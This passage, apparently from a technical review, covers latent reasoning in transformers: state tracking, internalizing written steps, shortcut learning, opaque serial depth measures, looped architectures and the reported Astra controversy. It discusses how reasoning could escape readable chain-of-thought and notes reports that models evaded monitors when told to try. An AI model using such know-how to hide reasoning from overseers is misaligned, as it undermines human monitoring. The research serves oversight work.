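The width result may well not carry over to tracking rearrangements of five objects. For a counter, one total can replace the whole chain, and a wider MLP can handle more totals. No such total is known for five objects. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with even rearrangements of five objects, doubling the width added about seven elements to the length a model could handle, while adding a few layers doubled that length. If we extend their fitted line slightly below the depths they tested, four layers reach about 17 elements and ten layers reach about 41. At 25 steps, the comparison between 4 and 10 layers should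 therefore reverse, with deeper models internalizing more often than wide ones.

Studies of direct training on five objects disagree. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a test with up to 64,000 state changes. Transformers trained on its data failed to learn the hardest level, which includes swapping the values of variables, even when tested on sequences like those in training. A range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels, where a program assigns fixed values to variables. They got much worse as sequences grew longer when variables were updated from their own old values, as a counter is, or from each other, and they got almost nothing right on the hardest problems.

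Models can learn to track state over shorter sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on lists of 100 random rearrangements of three or five objects. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 900,000 lists. The model had to give the arrangement after every rearrangement. It never received these answers as input text, so it computed each one in a single pass. Many of the trained models were nearly perfect on new lists of about the training length.

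No written steps were used at any stage, so this isn't internalization. It also differs from direct training in the sense of Tsilivis and colleagues, whose directly trained models learned only from the last state. Here the models also learned from the earlier states, which are easier to compute. The state after one rearrangement is just a copy, the state after two takes a single merge, and so on. Each list therefore contains easy problems as well as hard ones, which is probably one reason why 100 shuffles of five objects were learnable while 15 additions modulo 3 were not. Pretraining may be another.

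### How do language models track shuffles in one pass?

Li, Guo and Andreas also looked at how their models got the answers. They compared four methods that a transformer could use:

- go through the arrangements one at a time, one per layer
- compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects
- merge neighboring rearrangements, so that each layer doubles the length of the stretch a position covers
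- find out first whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, then get the rest of the answer by merging

To tell these methods apart, they changed the first rearrangement in a list so that the final arrangement changed too. They ran the model on the changed list, but at one layer they restored the original list's activations for the first t positions. If this brought back the original answer, the information about the first rearrangement was still in those positions at that layer. This information moves one position to the right per layer in a model that works one step at a time, whereas the distance doubles with every layer in a model that merges.

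All of the evidence pointed to the last two methods. The distances grew exponentially with depth, and so did the share of arrangements that a linear probe could read from the activations. No model showed signs of step-by-step tracking. More surprisingly, none showed signs of the fixed-depth method for three objects. The models used the more general method, which works for any number of objects, even though three objects can be tracked with less computation.

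Some models learned to merge and others to count swaps first. Which method a model learned could depend on only the order of its training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to merge if they had been pretrained and to count swaps first if they hadn't. Model size made little difference. The researchers could also steer a pretrained Pythia toward counting swaps first by initially training it only to tell whether the number of swaps was even or odd.

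The choice of method affects how accurate a model is on longer lists. Both kinds of model were essentially perfect up to about the training length, and their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Models that only merged generally stayed accurate to greater lengths. In the others, the two parts of the method failed separately, and the even-or-odd part stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong.

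Li, Guo and Andreas caution that their tests check necessary but not sufficient conditions for each method, and that the real computation is probably messier. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary text.

### Unfamiliar inputs

In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, models that wrote every state did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Models that had internalized the steps were much less likely to exceed 95% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, even when they were perfect on familiar ones. In two runs that the researchers followed over time, with counters modulo 3 and 4, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell steadily as the models wrote fewer steps.

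The unfamiliar inputs were the same length as those in training but tended to contain larger numbers. For a counter modulo 3, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 were equally likely in training but had probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64% in the test.

This matters little to a model that writes its steps. Each step combines one of three states with one of three inputs, and all nine combinations are common in training. But a model that adds up all the inputs first will get totals in the test that it has hardly seen in training. Over 25 steps, more than half of the test sequences add up to 40 or more, compared with only about 1 in 8,000 training sequences. About 30 of the 256,000 sequences in the last stage of removal would have totals that large.

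The same arithmetic explains the steady decline, since each deletion moves the test totals further from those in training. After ten deletions, the first state the model writes depends on 11 inputs, and the average test total is about 2.4 standard deviations above the training average. With 25 inputs, the difference is 3.7 standard deviations.

Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suggest that a shallow model has to take remainders over many inputs at once, which a single MLP may not learn robustly from evenly drawn sequences. They didn't check which totals their models got wrong, though, so the account above is still a hypothesis.

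The damage can also persist when the model writes out its steps. A model trained on a mixture of long and short chains did better on unfamiliar inputs when given a hint to write every step. A model trained by gradual removal did not recover this way, which suggests that its training had overwritten the step-by-step method as well as adding a fast one.

### A shortcut that ignores the order of subtraction

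Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that the same kind of model can learn either a step-by-step method or a faulty shortcut, depending on its training data. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of equations with one to five steps, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the value of c modulo 23 without writing out its working.

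When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems, and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though no six- or seven-step problems appeared in training. By swapping activations between runs, Lin and colleagues found that the result of each equation formed at the end of that equation and moved to the next equation in deeper layers. They confirmed this by limiting how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to their own equation, and its accuracy recovered quickly once they could also attend to the previous equation's result.

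So a transformer can learn to work through a chain in order inside its layers. The transformer here had 12 layers for five steps, whereas the counters had 15 or more steps and most of the models had four layers.

The model did much worse when it was trained on equations in random order. Even when the test equations were in the right order, its accuracy fell from 100% on two-step problems to 43% on five-step problems. Its errors depended on the variable's position in a subtraction. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems with the equations in the right order.

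| Equations that subtract the variable, such as b = 3 − a | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model adds up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. This works for the example above, where 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives 9. But it fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 then have to change sign. The correct answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23.

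A correct parallel method exists for these problems too. Each number's sign flips once for every later equation that subtracts the variable, just as each rotation of three cups reverses once for every earlier swap. The model has to count the flips and then add up the signed numbers. If the equations are shuffled, it must also work out which ones come later, but 12 layers should be enough for that when there are at most five steps. The failure is therefore not explained by the model's depth. During training, the model learned a simpler rule that was right on many of the examples and did not go on to learn the parallel method.

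The team saw the same pattern in four larger language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, when the models answered three-step problems immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted the variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations than on three-step problems with two of them. The result is weak evidence about current models, because these models are old and their training data isn't public.

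### Did internalization fail, or is this the price of a shortcut?

By the strict definition, the models of Tsilivis and colleagues failed to internalize their written steps, although a parallel method would have counted if it were always correct. The important question is whether the errors come from parallel computation itself or from training that constrained the parallel method only on familiar inputs.

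Most of the evidence favors the second reading. The same team's one-layer parity model also adds up its inputs in parallel but is correct on every string, probably because its MLP is fixed, so it has no table to learn. The models of Li, Guo and Andreas merge in pairs, which is also parallel but needs only small tables. Two arrangements of three objects can be combined in only 36 ways, and random training lists contain each combination many times. A model that merges should therefore remain accurate if some instructions become more frequent, although Li, Guo and Andreas tested longer lists, not changes in frequency.

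Deeper models did better on unfamiliar inputs for the counter modulo 2, but not for the counters modulo 3 and 5. This only partly fits the explanation that large tables are the problem, since more layers should then help by letting the model add the inputs in smaller groups. The deeper models may have used the same one-step sum as the shallow ones, because nothing in their training rewarded adding in smaller groups.

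To separate the two readings, one could make every possible total equally common in the training sequences during the last stage of removal and change nothing else. If the four-layer models then did well on the larger numbers, the problem was the training data. If they still failed, it would be more likely that models of this shape can't learn to carry out the whole procedure in one pass.

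## How much serial computation can a model do between written tokens?

Stepwise internalization changes a model's weights but not its number of layers, so every step that training removes from the text has to fit into a forward pass of fixed length. The number of layers gives a rough idea of how much serial work a pass can hold, but it isn't clear what counts as a layer. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether normalization is a separate layer and whether attention should count for more than a single matrix multiplication. They count elementary operations instead, and define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through an interpretable intermediate, such as a written token.

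### A network of depth nine

In their version of a circuit, the wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number, such as setting it to zero if it is negative. The depth of a network f_θ with weights θ is

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C),

where C must compute f_θ and may have only polynomially many gates in the number of weights.

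Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight, then sets negative results to zero. This has depth 2.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at the same time (depth 1). It adds the four products in pairs (depth 2) and sets negative totals to zero (depth 1), which makes 4.
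- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (depth 1) and adds the products (depth 2), which makes 3.

The network does 47 operations in total, but the longest chain has only 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

To measure a language model's opaque serial depth, someone first has to mark which nodes of the computation are interpretable, usually the tokens of the prompt and everything the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked nodes. GPT-2 Small's opaque serial depth was one forward pass both before and after it internalized nine-digit multiplication, because every written token ends one opaque stretch and starts another.

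### Where do 4,490 operations come from?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, for the longest text each model accepts. They did this once by hand and once with a program that reads a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Depth, by hand | Depth, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
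| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The hand calculations give about 170 to 190 operations per layer. Most layers of the 1B model, where attention reaches back only 512 tokens, have a depth of 169 operations. Attention accounts for 71 of these, the MLP for 28, four normalizations for 68, and two additions for the rest. Attention uses 14 of its 71 operations to normalize some vectors internally, so almost half of each layer's depth comes from normalization.

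Most of the remaining depth comes from long sums. The model's vectors have 1,152 entries, and adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds. The longest path through a layer contains seven sums of this length.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix is one step in an algorithm but has depth 12 here, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 reasoning steps in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two layers for each level of a threshold circuit, so the same 26 layers would give only 13 levels. Neither number measures how many dependent steps a trained Gemma model can perform in one pass.

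The figures are also upper bounds. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, which is generally intractable to find, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's code already describes one. The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses simplifications. For example, if a neuron multiplies six inputs by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant, the program counts one multiplication, three rounds of addition and one more addition, for a depth of 5. But three rounds are enough to add seven numbers, so the constant can be included in the same sum, which reduces the depth to 4.

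Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gives an upper bound of 4,096 on the depth of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The bound for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, is 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth. However, their example had 28 layers against Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it on texts of only 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. One bound may also be looser than the other.

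For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows as

O(L(log T + log D)).

Each layer contains a fixed number of long sums, over positions or over vector entries, and the depth of a sum grows with the logarithm of its length. For Gemma 3 27B, the total depth is exactly 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. A text eight times as long would add 60 operations, or about 0.5%, whereas doubling the number of layers would roughly double the depth.

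### Ways around the written token

Some architectures carry results forward without writing a token, through routes that a standard transformer lacks, and this can increase opaque serial depth enormously.

| Architecture | Longest opaque route | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers of one pass | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent layers | Up through the layers, and along the text from token to token | O((L + T) log D) |
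| Continuous latent chain of thought with N steps | Through N whole passes | O(N · L(log T + log D)) |
| Persistent uninterpretable memory | Through any number of earlier runs | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of operations can be as long as the text. With L layers and T tokens, the longest chain has about L + T steps rather than L × T, because a chain that has reached a higher layer can't return to a lower one. For 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, that is about 100,060 steps.

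In a continuous latent chain of thought, as in the 2024 method Coconut, the model feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token after each pass. A serial computation that reaches the last layer can then continue from the first, so its possible depth is the number of layers times the number of latent steps. With 60 layers and 100,000 steps, that is 6 million layers. This count assumes that nobody can read the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that open, since the vectors might still correspond to recognizable words.

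Memory has the same effect over longer periods if it stores activation vectors. When a model reads the vectors saved from one conversation during the next and then saves new ones, an item in memory can be the product of any amount of hidden computation. Memory stored as readable text wouldn't increase the depth of hidden computation.

A recurrent layer can have less serial depth than its step-by-step updates suggest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) notes that the recurrent architecture Mamba has an equivalent parallel form with only logarithmic extra depth. Its updates can be merged in pairs, just as two successive shuffles of five cups can be combined into one. Since depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even if it runs one token at a time in practice.

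Looped transformers are an intermediate case. They send their activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so it has the depth of eight layers but the weights of four.

Looping through a whole model k times multiplies its depth by k. Depth increases much more if the rounds of the loop also share a cache (the stored information that attention reads from earlier tokens). An early round at one token could then read what a late round computed at the previous token, so depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

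### Are loops better than written steps?

*To CoT or To Loop* (Kevin Xu and Issei Sato, 2025) compares chain of thought with looped models, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends the results to latent chains of thought. Both papers treat a reasoning problem as a graph of small computations, some of which need the results of others. A model that writes its steps can work through the graph one node at a time, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. A looped or latent model can compute all nodes at the same level at once, so it needs a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth.

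Merging 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes ten levels of merges. A looped transformer would need a number of iterations proportional to the number of levels, while a model that writes down every merge would need about a thousand tokens. But the looped model has to be wide enough to hold a whole level at once. In the 2026 construction, its number of weights grows with the size of the graph, whereas the model that writes its steps can stay small.

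Xu and Sato also prove limits on what written steps can do. Let TCᵏ be the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ can solve, where n is the input length. TC⁰ is the fixed-depth case. With about (log n)ᵏ iterations, looped and latent models of polynomial width and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ.

A model that writes (log n)ᵏ tokens stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. A fixed-depth circuit can replace any block of log n written tokens, so we can cut the chain into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks, replace each with a circuit, and stack the circuits. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, as theorists expect, then (log n)ᵏ loops of latent reasoning can do things that (log n)ᵏ written tokens can't. For instance, about (log n)² loops are enough to solve a system of linear equations, but (log n)² written tokens aren't if this problem lies outside TC¹.

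This is an advantage in speed, since both types of model can solve every problem in P given polynomially many steps. Counting steps also favors loops, because each iteration recomputes every position in the text, while writing a token computes only one new position. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that modern hardware handles parallel work efficiently, so an iteration and a token take similar time.

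Written steps have an advantage over latent steps in tasks that benefit from randomness. Suppose we want to know roughly how many settings of 100 switches satisfy a condition such as "switches 1 and 2 are on, or switch 3 is off". There are too many settings to check, but random samples can give a good estimate. A model can choose its written tokens at random, so it can sample this way, while the latent models that Xu and Sato analyze compute deterministically. They prove that written steps can approximate some counts that latent steps can't, assuming that some counting problems have efficient randomized approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. The proof wouldn't apply to a looped model that received random numbers along with its input, because the advantage comes from the random choices.

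Their experiments compared looped transformers with models that wrote different numbers of steps.

| Task | Looped transformer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combining moves from a non-solvable group | 0.8% with 4 loops, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Finding out whether a route exists | 95.8% with 4 loops, 99% with 6 | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 48.2% with 32 steps, 82.5% with 64 |
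| Edit distance | 90.7% with 8 loops | 87.5% with 32 steps, 94.8% with 64 |

The first row is also relevant to internalization. For the shortened chains, Xu and Sato trained models both with stepwise internalization and by selecting evenly spaced steps, and reported the better result. On sequences of 64 moves, 32 written steps were enough for perfect accuracy. The models therefore internalized half the steps of an NC1-complete task, which He and colleagues' models had failed to do. With 16 steps, accuracy was about the same as random guessing among 120 answers.

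### Which intermediates count as readable?

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which nodes someone marks as interpretable. For example, a model with the depth of Gemma 3 1B that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning has an opaque serial depth of 4,490 if the tokens count as interpretable and about 4.5 million if they don't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a node is interpretable by whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at it, and by what training optimized it to do. Models first learn to imitate human text, which gives their tokens roughly the meanings that people give them. Reinforcement learning on hard problems then rewards text that is useful to the model, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that the chains of thought of current reasoning models are still fairly interpretable, but that much more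 of this training could change that.

Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgment with fixed rules about how a node came to be. A node counts as a bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- It outputs only symbols that got their meaning from this pretraining, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of the text.
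- Nobody has modified the model to treat these symbols as a different kind of data.

The second condition excludes Coconut's vectors and new symbols that a model learns to use without any link to human language. The third prevents a developer from converting a model's activations into blocks of text, feeding the text back in and decoding it into activations again. Such a system would seem to reason in words, but the words would only encode its hidden state. The rules also forbid training the model by sending gradients back through written tokens, since this could turn the tokens into arbitrary signals for later layers.

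Under these rules, a developer can work out the depth before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. They can only find out whether people will be able to follow the model's reasoning after they have paid to train it.

Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they allow up to 10²⁶ gates in a circuit. Multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the results and setting a negative total to zero takes one of these gates, instead of three under the earlier rules. With this and other savings, they get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of 4,490. Because absolute depths depend so much on conventions, they recommend that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

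For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, their depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and about a million tokens, this gives a depth of 5,100. A latent chain of 1,000 steps in the same model would have a depth of 5.1 million. None of the open-weight models with written reasoning exceeds 17,000.

Depth has grown slowly. Among open-weight models, it is roughly proportional to the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with a standard rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of training compute. Assuming compute grows fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

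This forecast assumes that developers keep building models the same way. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) note in *Computational depth is all you need* that leading models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, and call for networks many orders of magnitude deeper. Their own small language models kept improving as layers were added, up to 128.

Two recent models also depart from the trend. Kimi-K3 uses recurrent layers that are harder to run in parallel than Mamba's, and Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalization loops in each of its 61 layers, and each loop has a depth of about 100, for a total of about 12,200. But a loop processes only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hold any concerning reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the high total as a flaw in their measure.

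### Astra and GPT-4

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the company was using recurrent depth, also called looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but some of their reasoning never appears as text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

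OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X on September 2 that the computation graphs of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him, and promised to share more about the architecture later.

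If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't be running a long latent chain of thought, because that would multiply its depth by hundreds or thousands. Astral Codex Ten explains his argument by noting that looping through 60 layers twice gives a model no more serial depth than an ordinary 120-layer model has, and nobody objects to 120-layer models.

But the figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4, and Pachocki didn't say how he measured depth. The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the change. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual growth rate of 22% a year, depth would take more than three years to double.

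Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent. In response to Pachocki, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Looping makes this easier because a developer can increase a model's depth without adding weights. But each extra loop makes every written token more expensive to compute, which discourages going further.

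### Less informative text at the same depth

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how much serial reasoning a model could leave out of its text. It doesn't measure how much the model actually leaves out, which ordinary training can change without changing the depth. The clearest case is stepwise internalization, a training method from Deng and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that it leaves depth unchanged because it adds neither layers nor new kinds of output.

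The same is true if reinforcement learning gradually makes a model's written steps unreadable. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, garbled tokens still count as bottlenecks because of how they originated. The rules deliberately ignore legibility, since a measure that depended on it could not be applied before training. Such a measure might also tempt developers to train models to write clean English, which could make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning. But ignoring legibility means that two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much a reader learns from their written steps.

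Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to detect misbehavior from written reasoning may be fragile when training procedures, data or scale change. Pachocki, a co-author, also calls such monitoring fragile in his post about Astra and says it is getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture, according to the Chinese translation in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). OpenAI reports that models like Astra could evade its monitors when told to try. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to this, but say the cause is unclear.

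People may not be able to follow a model's reasoning even when every bottleneck is readable text. A text diffusion model, for example, revises a whole passage at once over several rounds. The answer in its draft might change from 8 in one round to 7 in the next. Both drafts are plain English, so the model has low opaque serial depth, but they don't show why the answer changed.

Serial depth also doesn't measure how much computation runs in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a swarm of deeply recurrent models that communicate through activations instead of text. The swarm may have little more serial depth than one such model, but it does far more computation that nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking the total amount of this opaque computation separately.

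## How much multi-step reasoning could training move out of written tokens?

We can draw the dependencies of a counter or a product exactly. Everyday reasoning mixes steps that can run side by side with steps that have to wait for each other, so we first need to separate the two. Take a word problem like those in GSM8K:

Every day, a bakery sells 40 loaves at $3, 120 rolls at $0.50 and 6 cakes at $15. It uses 20 kg of flour at $2 per kg, and it pays two people $12 an hour for five hours each. It saves half its profit. How many days does it take to save $1,100 for an oven?

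A written solution has 11 steps. In the table, each round uses only results from earlier rounds.

| Round | Steps that can run at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loaves $120, rolls $60, cakes $90, flour $40, hours worked 10 |
| 2 | Income $270, wages $120 |
| 3 | Costs $160 |
| 4 | Profit $110 |
| 5 | Daily savings $55 |
| 6 | Days needed 20 |

The longest chain has six steps, from the hours worked to the number of days, but regrouping shortens it to three. A model can compute all five products at once (wages are 2 × 5 × 12), add them with the right signs to get 110, and then divide double the oven's price by 110. It also has to work out from the text which numbers belong together, and each operation may take several layers. Even so, three steps should fit into a model with 60 layers.

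A short plan can be much more serial. Suppose a school must fit 20 exams into four time slots so that no student has two exams at once. We can place the exams one by one, but each placement restricts the later ones, and if an exam has no slot left, we must go back and change an earlier choice. Checking every timetable in parallel would avoid this chain of steps, but there are 4²⁰ timetables, about 1.1 trillion. This is the graph coloring problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody knows a general way to shorten the chain.

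If depth were the only obstacle, training should be able to remove the written steps from the bakery problem but have much more trouble removing them from the timetable problem.

### Word problems without working

Language models that haven't been trained to answer without written steps do badly when they try, even on short word problems. In the experiments described earlier, Kurtulush found a large gap in GSM8K accuracy with and without written steps. Kurtulush also sorted the problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. The table shows results for the largest of the three models, which has 64 layers.

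| Calculations in the solution | Problems | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

Direct answers were about as accurate with three calculations as with one, but accuracy fell sharply beyond three. The labels count all the calculations in a problem, not the longest chain of dependent ones, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a pass is limited to about three steps. The bakery problem would be labeled as 11 steps, although three dependent rounds are enough. The decline could reflect the total number of calculations as well as the length of the longest chain. Separating the two would require varying the chain's length while keeping the number of calculations fixed.

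Memorized answers don't explain the gap. When Kurtulush tested the 64-layer model on versions of the problems with different names and numbers, its accuracy fell from 40% to 30% without written steps and from 94% to 90% with them.

Written steps added only 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The models already got 69% to 95% right without them. Kurtulush had wrongly predicted that written steps would lower scores on such shallow tasks. The high scores without written steps may partly come from test questions in the models' training data, so they are weak evidence that the questions need only shallow computation.

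Written steps clearly hurt in only one case. On HumanEval, where models write short Python functions, written steps lowered the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 74% to 46%, but raised the 32-billion-weight model's score from 62% to 85%. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. This comparison is weak evidence about single passes, because the "direct" answers could be up to 256 tokens long and code is itself a sequence of written steps.

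### Chains of remembered facts

Some questions require a model to recall one fact to know which fact to recall next. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, first to 86 and then to radon. Ryan Greenblatt tested many models on questions like this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The models had to answer immediately, and he chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

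He also tried adding filler tokens after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Filler tokens | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, which got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly.

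Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response wrong if it included reasoning. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning still significantly inflated its scores.

Another of his experiments shows the cost of a dependent step more directly. Models first had to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. The two facts don't depend on each other, so a model can recall them in parallel. In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, which adds one more hop. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%, and Opus 4.5's from 86% to 7%. (The harder version drew on slightly different facts.)

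Opus 4.5 can follow longer chains if it doesn't have to recall the links from its weights. When Greenblatt put tables with all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, it did two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Recalling the links may be harder because a model stores many facts in particular layers. If the first hop finishes above the layer that holds the second fact, the model can't retrieve that fact in the same pass.

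How a model learned the facts also seems to matter. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them without written steps, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

### Room to work without depth

Gemini 3 Pro does better with filler tokens. These tokens add no serial depth, so a lack of layers wasn't the only reason it failed without them.

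*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and math benchmarks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 newer models on tasks including four-digit multiplication and arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 72% to 82% on multiplication and from 46% to 57% on arithmetic. Several other models gained little or nothing.

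Without filler tokens, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the products and 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 33% and 23% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI hasn't published how the two models differ, so the improvement could come from more layers, better training or both. GPT-5.5 is one of three models that had to generate the filler tokens themselves, which could bias the comparison with and without filler. But its scores without filler suggest that it can multiply four-digit numbers and evaluate short nested expressions without written steps.

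It isn't clear what models do with filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, so the benefit there can't have come from working on the problem at those positions. The choice of filler also matters. Lists of animals or colors made another Qwen model stop using the required answer format, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

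Training Qwen3-235B to use filler tokens through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave no benefit that lasted at test time. However, *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can learn to use filler tokens inside fixed "memory blocks" as a workspace for reasoning. Earlier attempts suggest that this takes a carefully designed training signal.

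### What has distillation removed?

In 2024, researchers tried to train several slow procedures into Llama-2-70B-chat. They ran each procedure on unlabeled questions and, for tasks with a single right answer, kept only the answers that the model gave consistently over several attempts. They then discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model to give the final response directly.

This worked for three procedures. One rephrased an unclear question before answering it. Another rewrote the prompt to remove irrelevant material and biased opinions. The third judged the quality of other models' answers by splitting the evaluation into parts, doing each part separately and merging the results. After training only on the final verdicts, the model scored higher than the full procedure in all eight categories of a benchmark for such judgments. In math, the model scored 77% and the full procedure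 scored 62%.

Chain of thought on GSM8K was the exception. The researchers concluded that complex math reasoning can't be distilled in this way.

The dependencies between steps may explain the difference, since the parts of an evaluation can run in parallel and rephrasing a question adds only a step or two before the answer. But the training method probably mattered too, because the model learned from final answers alone, as in direct training. Mistral 7B reached 51% on GSM8K when its steps were removed gradually. The failure is therefore better evidence about this training method than about what one pass can do.

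#### Hiding the reasoning from the student

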